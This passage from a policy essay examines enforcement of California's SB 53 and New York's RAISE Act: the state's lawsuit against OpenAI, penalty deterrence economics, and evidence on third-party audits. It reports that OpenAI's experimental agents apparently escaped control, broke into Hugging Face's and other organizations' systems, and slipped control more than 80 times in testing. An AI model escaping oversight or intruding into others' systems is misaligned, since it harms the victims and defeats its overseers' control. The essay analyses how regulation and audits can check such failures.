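OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and some observers doubted its motives for asking California for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the cost of monitoring would fall hardest on smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Calvin, who has often criticized OpenAI,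 welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

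### An investigation, a subpoena and a lawsuit

State attorneys general have powers that don't depend on SB 53. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The coalition complained that the company had run an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

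California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own formal investigation. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, 2026, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. This was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

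California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI includes no separate claim under SB 53, the state's new AI law. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. The first is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems. The second is that unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people and that its dangers outweigh its social value. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

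The alleged facts seem to fit SB 53 quite well. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control with constant oversight, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 covers both misleading safety statements and breaches of a developer's own framework.

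The older laws are probably easier to use than SB 53, which would require the state to connect each misleading statement to catastrophic risk or show that OpenAI broke a specific commitment in its framework. Trying to show a broken commitment could cause the same kind of argument over ambiguous wording that followed the Midas Project's complaint. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can simply argue that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead the public. The state is asking for court orders to change how OpenAI develops and tests models, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

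During the investigation, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a figure that no incident report had included. The company counted these incidents itself, and they were not necessarily cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but Bonta's office says it can't tell because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. The office describes the response to its subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An attorney general can ask questions that SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to answer, but getting full answers may take a court order. Bonta's office also began asking questions only after the victim had noticed an attack.

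OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In September, OpenAI had adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean toward transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

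Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some merit. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. A developer that counted its failures carefully and told the state would look worse than one that never counted. If OpenAI's figure of 80 helps the state win, other developers may be more reluctant to keep such a count. The state would answer that it is suing over an attack on another company and over misleading assurances, and that it wants more disclosure from OpenAI.

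## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

A developer that files a false report, or no report, risks a penalty. Economists have modeled the decision to take this kind of risk since the 1960s, and most of the evidence on how well the model fits real companies comes from studies of pollution.

### What a firm that weighs only money would do

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. He explained why some people offend by differences in their costs and benefits, without assuming unusual motives. He meant the model to cover white-collar crime and tax evasion as well as robbery.

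In Heyes (1998), a firm that cares only about expected profit complies if complying costs no more than the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a filter costs $200,000 a year, the fine for not having one is $1 million, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the firm doesn't buy the filter. It would buy one if the fine rose to $2 million or if inspectors caught one offender in five. Compliance costs vary between firms, so as the expected penalty rises, firms with higher costs also comply.

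In this simple version, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the detection probability, and it costs the state far less because it needs no extra inspectors. Becker also noted a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offenses more than a change in the punishment. California and New York have less choice because their statutes cap the fine. Once the attorney general is asking for the maximum, only better detection or counting more violations can increase the expected penalty.

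### What a firm should pay if it confesses

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended the model to firms that can report their own offenses. A firm that stays silent expects to pay the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. If the regulator charges a firm that confesses slightly less than that, confessing is cheaper. Deterrence barely changes, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay almost as much as before.

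Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule that carries a $1 million penalty. An agency inspects 100 firms at random, at a cost of $20,000 each, and finds every violation at the firms it inspects. A guilty firm that stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million, so it expects to lose $100,000. The agency now offers to settle with any firm that confesses for $99,000. All 200 guilty firms confess, and the agency inspects only 80 of the other 800, which saves it $400,000. It collects $19.8 million in settlements, compared with about $20 million from the 20 guilty firms it would otherwise have caught, and learns of 180 violations it would have missed.

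The agency still has to inspect, because firms confess out of fear of inspection. The discount for confessing must also match the chance of detection. If the agency charged confessing firms $500,000, every guilty firm in the example would keep quiet. If it charged them nothing, a firm could break the rule, keep the savings and confess for free. The EPA's Audit Policy prevents firms from keeping the savings by recovering that money, but its discount doesn't vary with the chance of detection.

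SB 53's penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), offers no such discount. The attorney general could probably publish a policy of asking for less than the maximum. But a developer that had skipped a promised safety test, and thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, would confess only if it expected to pay less than $100,000 in total, including legal fees and the cost of any lawsuits the confession provoked. A discount on the state's fine alone might therefore not be enough.

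The same problem affects incident reports. Reporting an incident is not an admission of a violation, but it may lead to an investigation. If a developer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a report will cost it $2 million in legal fees, the expected cost of reporting is $500,000. The expected cost of concealing the incident is at most $100,000 if the state discovers one concealed incident in ten and seeks only SB 53's penalty.

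### The arithmetic for California and New York

A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than California's maximum fine for one violation. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The table gives the detection probability at which the expected fine, assuming the maximum is imposed, would equal the gain from a single violation. The amounts in its examples are illustrative, not estimates of actual costs.

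| Gain from the violation | What the gain might be | Detection probability needed, $1 million fine | Detection probability needed, $3 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Staff time saved by not writing a report | 5% | 2% |
| $300,000 | An outside evaluation that the framework promised | 30% | 10% |
| $1 million | A longer program of tests | 100% | 33% |
| $1.4 million | One day's revenue at the $500 million line | No probability is high enough | 47% |
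| $9.6 million | One week's revenue at the $500 million line | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough |

A day's revenue usually overstates what a company gains by releasing a model a day early, because it would have kept selling its older models and some customers would have bought the new one later. But a serious safety problem can delay a release by weeks, and in a close race a developer may fear losing customers permanently. The maximum fine is the same for much larger companies. A developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, or $1 million about every 14 minutes.

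The fines look much more likely to deter companies from skipping simple paperwork. A transparency report costs little to write, and anyone can see that a well-known company has released a model without one. If the attorney general reliably sued, a $1 million fine would be more than enough. False statements are harder to find. If they came to light about one time in three, like the accounting misconduct that Dyck and colleagues studied, the expected penalty would be at most $333,000 in California and $1 million for a repeat violation in New York.

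New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement adds up to $365,000 a year. Morrison Foerster notes that the state can also collect the fees the company should have paid.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts that New York's legislature first wrote into the RAISE Act.

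### How the count of violations changes the answer

Neither statute defines what counts as one violation, and how courts count violations could matter more than the size of each fine. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons but skips the test for a new release. It then claims in its transparency report and in two quarterly summaries to the state that it followed the framework. A court might treat all of this as one decision and impose a single penalty of up to $1 million. But the text of SB 53 published by AGORA creates separate duties to follow the framework, publish the transparency report, send the summaries and avoid false statements, so a court could find at least four violations.

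Four violations would raise the maximum penalty to $4 million in California. In New York, the maximum would be $10 million if the court treated the last three as later violations rather than as part of the first. Deterring a company that stood to gain $1.4 million would then require a 35 percent chance of detection in California and a 14 percent chance in New York.

Counting by the day would have a much larger effect. If the developer left the false report on its website for 90 days, the maximum would be $90 million in California and $268 million in New York. A court might hesitate to read the statutes this way. New York's legislators included "each day" only in the penalty for not filing a disclosure statement, which suggests that they didn't intend a daily count for the main duties.

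California courts have counted violations generously under other laws. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation of the false-advertising law for each person who had heard the false claims. Courts don't always count by victim, and they can reduce a total that seems unreasonable. But the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court did count by victim, 400 misled Californians would be enough to match SB 53's maximum for one violation, and 100,000 would bring the maximum to $250 million. This may be another reason why California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the older law.

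### One fine changes how other plants behave

American paper mills mostly complied with their discharge limits in the 1990s, although the simple model predicts that they would have ignored them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large mills, which had to report their discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators found 423 violations involving two common pollutants and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. In an average month, only slightly more than 2 percent of the mills were in violation.

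Shimshack and Ward argue that mills don't know exactly how strict their regulator is, so they learn from how it treats nearby mills. They used each mill's history to estimate how likely it was to break its limits with and without each fine. One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on mills that had not paid the fine was nearly as strong as on the one that had, and it fell to about 27 percent in the second year. Formal notices and orders without fines had no detectable effect.

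The existence of a fine mattered much more than its size. A 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11 percent, so doubling the fine would have reduced them by roughly 7 percent. This is encouraging for states with modest maximum fines, because it suggests that one early case could change the behavior of a whole industry.

However, a mill could have responded to a neighbor's fine by underreporting its pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by checking whether mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present, and they found no significant difference. They acknowledge that a mill could have escaped their test by cutting its discharges for the visit, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand. The result also rests on 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities in the sample.

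Fines can also shift pollution to other plants. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) examined several hundred large manufacturers covered by the Clean Water Act. It confirmed that a fine reduced pollution at other plants under the same regulator, including plants in other industries. But pollution rose at nearby plants in the same industry that answered to a different regulator. The likely reason is competition, since a plant that cuts production to stay within its limits leaves customers for its rivals. By a rough calculation, these increases offset as much as 70 percent of the improvement at other plants in the state.

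AI developers can't escape a state's rules as easily as a paper mill in the next state can, because they sell everywhere and both laws can reach developers based elsewhere. Strict enforcement is more likely to benefit foreign companies that ignore state regulators and frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which the states can't fine under either act's main penalty clause.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

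The mills are an example of what economists call the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988. As Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman summarize it in *Regulatory Dealing*, the EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees, and when it does, the penalties are small compared with the cost of complying, but firms still comply much of the time.

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record, watching one closely and punishing it more severely while mostly leaving the other alone. A closely watched firm may spend more on compliance than it would lose in fines that year, because good behavior can return it to the less closely watched group. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in a laboratory, with participants moving between the groups, compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. Heyes and Rickman suggest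 a different bargain, in which the agency tolerates some of a firm's violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

The paradox of high compliance under weak enforcement may be smaller than it looks. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, studied Norway, where inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations seemed rare. They found that minor violations were common and mostly unpunished, while firms that committed serious ones faced a credible threat of harsh punishment, roughly as Becker's model would predict. In an earlier draft, *A dissolving paradox*, they recommended skepticism toward the claim that firms comply more than the standard theory implies. Much of the evidence for high compliance also comes from firms' own reports, and self-audits in Norway missed many violations that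 inspectors found.

If Nyborg and Telle are right, a developer will probably take its paperwork less seriously than an incident that could bring a large lawsuit. Harrington's approach would be difficult under SB 53, which doesn't provide for regular inspections that officials could increase. New York has more room to try it, because its AI office can impose additional reporting requirements. The office might be able to require, by rule, more frequent or detailed reports from developers with a record of violations.

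### Whether exposure costs more than the fine

A company whose misconduct becomes public may also lose customers, partners and investors. The finance researchers Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated this loss in a 2008 study of 585 companies that faced SEC enforcement for misstating their finances. They started with the fall in each company's share price, subtracted the part that corrected the earlier inflated price and the part that reflected fines and lawsuits, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. The reputational loss was more than seven times as large as all the legal penalties combined.

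Polluters, by contrast, seem to lose almost nothing from damage to their reputations. A 2005 study of environmental violations by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that share prices fell by about as much as the companies paid in fines, damages and cleanup costs. When a company falsifies its accounts, investors stop trusting its other numbers and it has to pay more to borrow. A polluting paper mill still sells the same paper, so its customers have less reason to leave.

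A study of British financial firms by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) supports this explanation. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but the researchers found none when it harmed other people. All three studies estimate reputational losses from share prices, so they miss damage that emerges slowly, and their estimates depend on how well investors predicted the legal costs.

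Some evidence suggests that pollution affects investors in other ways. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a research review for the EPA, cites work by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen in which companies with poor environmental records had lower market values, and companies whose share prices fell later reduced their toxic releases. So reputation may add some deterrence, but probably less than it does for accounting fraud.

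A false statement about catastrophic risk could concern a danger to strangers or to the developer's own customers. If the main danger is to strangers, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped to build, customers may react as paper buyers do. If the same carelessness lets a model break into a customer's systems, that customer has its own reason to leave.

### A reporting duty that the regulator barely enforced

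In clinical trial reporting, violations are easy to see but the regulator doesn't punish them. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to publish their results on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 for each day of delay, so a sponsor that was a year late could owe over $3.6 million. The website lists registered trials with their dates, so anyone can see which results are missing.

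In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had published results on time for 41 percent of them, and on time or late for 64 percent. The FDA, which enforces the reporting deadline, had not fined anybody. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021.

The expected penalty therefore depends on both the chance that somebody notices a violation and the chance that a fine follows. In the simple model, every violation that is noticed leads to a fine. Here outsiders could identify thousands of late trials, but the chance that a sponsor would pay anything was close to zero. Sponsors could see this, and Shimshack and Ward's account of the mills implies that they would lower their estimate of the chance of a fine. A missing transparency report from a famous AI developer would be just as visible, and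 would cost the company just as little if the attorney general did nothing.

Sponsors did eventually report most of the results, so they had reasons other than fines to do so. Trials sponsored by industry were much more likely to comply than those run by universities and other noncommercial sponsors. Drug companies have compliance departments, and they also need the FDA's approval for their next product. Large AI developers have the lawyers but don't need an attorney general's permission to release a model, so the comparison gives only partial reason to expect that they will comply.

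### Pressures on AI developers besides the fine

*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Shimshack's survey of research on pollution, safety and tax rules, concludes that enforcement deters violations but can't explain all of firms' behavior. AI developers face several pressures other than enforcement, though most have yet to produce a measurable result.

A court order could cost a company more than a fine. If a judge barred a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold from selling its models for a month, the company would lose about $42 million in revenue, more than 40 times California's maximum fine for one violation. California is seeking court orders against OpenAI, but an order to improve testing might cost much less than a ban on sales. Other states can also sue under their own consumer laws, so a company that misled users nationwide could face many lawsuits over the same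 statement.

Employees can sue over retaliation under SB 53, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can win only court orders and attorneys' fees. SB 53 itself therefore doesn't deter retaliation with the threat of damages, although an employee might have a claim under another law.

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions the possible loss of customers' goodwill. The best evidence for pressure from customers in the pollution research is indirect. Shimshack's review describes a 2007 study by Sarah Stafford that found fewer hazardous-waste violations at facilities with more local competitors, perhaps because their customers could easily go elsewhere. AI customers can also choose among several suppliers, but they often can't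 tell whether a developer's safety claims are true, and they may prefer the more capable model even if they have doubts.

Pressure from investors depends on who owns the developer. A developer whose shares aren't publicly traded has no daily share price to fall, though its backers could demand better terms in the next funding round. In a large listed group, a false safety statement by the AI laboratory may matter too little to move the group's share price. A parent company may also feel protected if a subsidiary is legally responsible. Shimshack's review cites research which found that chemical plants owned by subsidiaries released toxic substances at higher rates than other plants.

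The biggest difference from the older regimes is that neither AI law imposes personal liability. Shimshack and Ward considered the mills' reports fairly trustworthy partly because employees risked prison for falsifying them. Executives of AI developers might still lose their jobs. A second 2008 study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93 percent of the 2,206 people whom regulators held responsible for financial misrepresentation had left their companies by the end of the enforcement period. However, the SEC had already brought cases against those companies, and no state has yet won a case over an AI developer's safety statements.

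## Whether outside auditors make self-certification reliable

A regulator with too few inspectors can require firms to hire private auditors, but each auditor then earns its income from the firm it is checking, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which economists and the state's pollution regulator tested what happens when firms can no longer choose or pay their auditors.

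### Gujarat's plants and the auditors they paid

Since 1996 a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid their auditors, under rules that were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could ban an auditor for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row.

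Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, judging by their prices. Collecting and analyzing the samples properly cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, yet plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as $200. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

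The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

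Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that remained under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
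| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particulates, while repeat readings showed that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. For most plants, the auditors reported readings slightly under the limit, which would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

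The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Better auditors volunteering for it can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new system.

Average pollution also fell at the plants with assigned auditors. In a survey about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because accurate audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to punish what they revealed. The board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70 percent of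 cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The average is sensitive to a few control plants with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine. About 30 percent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, so the better auditors did not report on all the plants in their group.

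The researchers made all the changes together, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment or repeat visits each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay mattered. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people making the repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors.

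### A certifier that gave notice of its visits

The auditors in Gujarat seem to have known their numbers were false, but a paid certifier can also fail because its client deceives it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Implants are among the products that need outside review before they can carry the CE mark, and PIP had hired the German certification body TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system.

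According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff could hide the industrial gel before each visit. French health inspectors found the gel in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. By then roughly 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

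The woman who brought the case argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown it was not using the approved gel. The court held that EU law did not generally require certifiers to examine records, test products or make unannounced visits, though they had to act if evidence suggested a product broke the rules. French and German courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable for the harm. The EU now requires medical device certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

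An auditor assigned at random might also have missed PIP's fraud if it had followed the same routine. The repeat visits in Gujarat worked because the colleges came unannounced and took their own samples.

### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to nonpublic information. They would examine the whole company, including how its staff use unreleased models, because a sound test of one model can't show whether managers ignored the result. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, theft of models or user data, and broader social harms such as addiction.

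They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** would leave the auditor with fewer assumptions to take on trust.
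- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocated its compute, internal governance documents and interviews with staff. The compute records would be particularly useful to California and New York because they could establish whether a training run passed 10^26 operations. But auditors would normally see them only at companies that had already accepted they were covered or had volunteered for an audit.

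Brundage and colleagues propose starting every frontier developer at AAL-1 and moving the most advanced ones to AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. So even a good audit today could not rule out a deception like PIP's.

An audit also goes out of date when the company changes the model. Under one proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt new reviews, with automated checks in between.

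Under the proposal, auditors could change the scope of their work as problems emerged. Current practice can fall well short of this. METR and Redwood Research, for example, accepted limits in their Hugging Face investigation.

### Who chooses the AI auditor

Several American proposals would have the government license private *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) to check AI developers. Supporters argue that these organizations understand the technology better than a state agency and can update their standards faster than a legislature can. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version of the idea into a model bill.

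The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. An organization that wanted more business would then have a reason to be lenient. Licensing would not necessarily prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors were lenient even though the regulator could revoke their licenses.

The essay's alternative is to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless developers more. That would be better than relying on an auditor who loses a client by being honest. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, and the damage from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people would far exceed any likely limit. Insurers also have little data on which to base prices. CSIS's *The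 Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI risks from their policies and recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply data on losses. It also recommends preparing a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb, and licensing IVOs. Insurers might therefore still need audits.

Brundage and colleagues accept that payment by the audited company is a problem. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would come closer to Gujarat's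 repeat visits if it redid some audits instead of only reviewing the paperwork.

### Audit rules in California, Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The only remaining provisions on outside review are the disclosures about outside evaluators.

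Illinois went further. Its SB 315 requires the independent audits every year from 2028.

The legislature's record shows that another California bill, SB 813, passed, although AI Frontiers reports that it failed this session. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces that record, shows that the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0 on August 30, 2026, and that Governor Newsom signed it on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. A California State Senate press release confirms the signing and gives January 1 as the law's effective date.

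The essay is right about one part of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Legislators dropped that protection. Under the final law, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not decide the case.

Under SB 813, developers can choose whether to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognizing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule prevents a company from openly buying a favorable conclusion, but the company can still hire a different IVO for its next assessment.

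A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), Newsom signed it as Chapter 178. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit an AI company's compliance with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register. Auditors may not have interests that would compromise their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

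Together, the two laws give California certified auditors, independence rules and the threat of removal. Gujarat already had similar safeguards when its auditors were falsifying reports. California has not adopted the measures the researchers added there: assigned auditors, payment from a common fund and routine repeat checks.

Connecticut created a pilot program in an AI law enacted in the spring of 2026. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability.

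Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the bill, noting that drug companies don't decide whether their own trial results are good enough. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

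Supporters of outside checks don't all want the same kind. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, an author from Fathom describes independent verification as a crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. Laws like SB 53 need the audit most, because they make a developer's own promises binding.

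### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

Skeptics of AI audits have reason to worry about false comfort, since both Gujarat's old audit system and PIP's certificate gave outsiders false assurances. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging because the same firms' audits became much more accurate without new technology. It also shows that a bad audit system can look respectable for years if nobody repeats any of the readings. A voluntary law like SB 813 could also create false comfort, because the companies that volunteer will tend to be those that expect to pass.

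The cost of audits also seems manageable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner water and air. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because the benefit would depend on the unknown probability of a catastrophe. But a thorough audit that cost $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The Government Operations Agency estimated that overseeing auditors under an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). An unusually cheap AI audit should raise suspicion, as cheap audits should have in Gujarat.

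The experiment is less informative about the shortage of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI has far fewer candidates. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that the field is young and that evaluators work without shared standards. Tech Policy Press describes many of them as small and at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote AI audits, doesn't plan to perform any, and leaves open who will. If there were only three or four qualified auditors, random assignment would have few to choose from, and one large client could still provide most of an auditor's income. A common fund would help more, because no single client could then threaten to take its money elsewhere.

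Some money for audits could come from outside the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include philanthropic organizations, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers below executive level. Brundage expects that large customers may also start demanding audits before they buy. But customers care most about whether a product works and keeps their data safe, so they may not pay to check whether it could help someone else build a weapon.

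The evidence from Gujarat is weakest against the objection that AI has no standard for acceptable risk. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and a second team could repeat the measurement at the same chimney. Two AI evaluators could agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. Repeat checks could work for narrower claims, such as whether the developer ran every test that its framework promised, recorded the results correctly and used the amount of compute it stated. A second evaluator could also rerun one test in five on the same version of the model, if the developer had to preserve that version. This would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not a test that was too easy.

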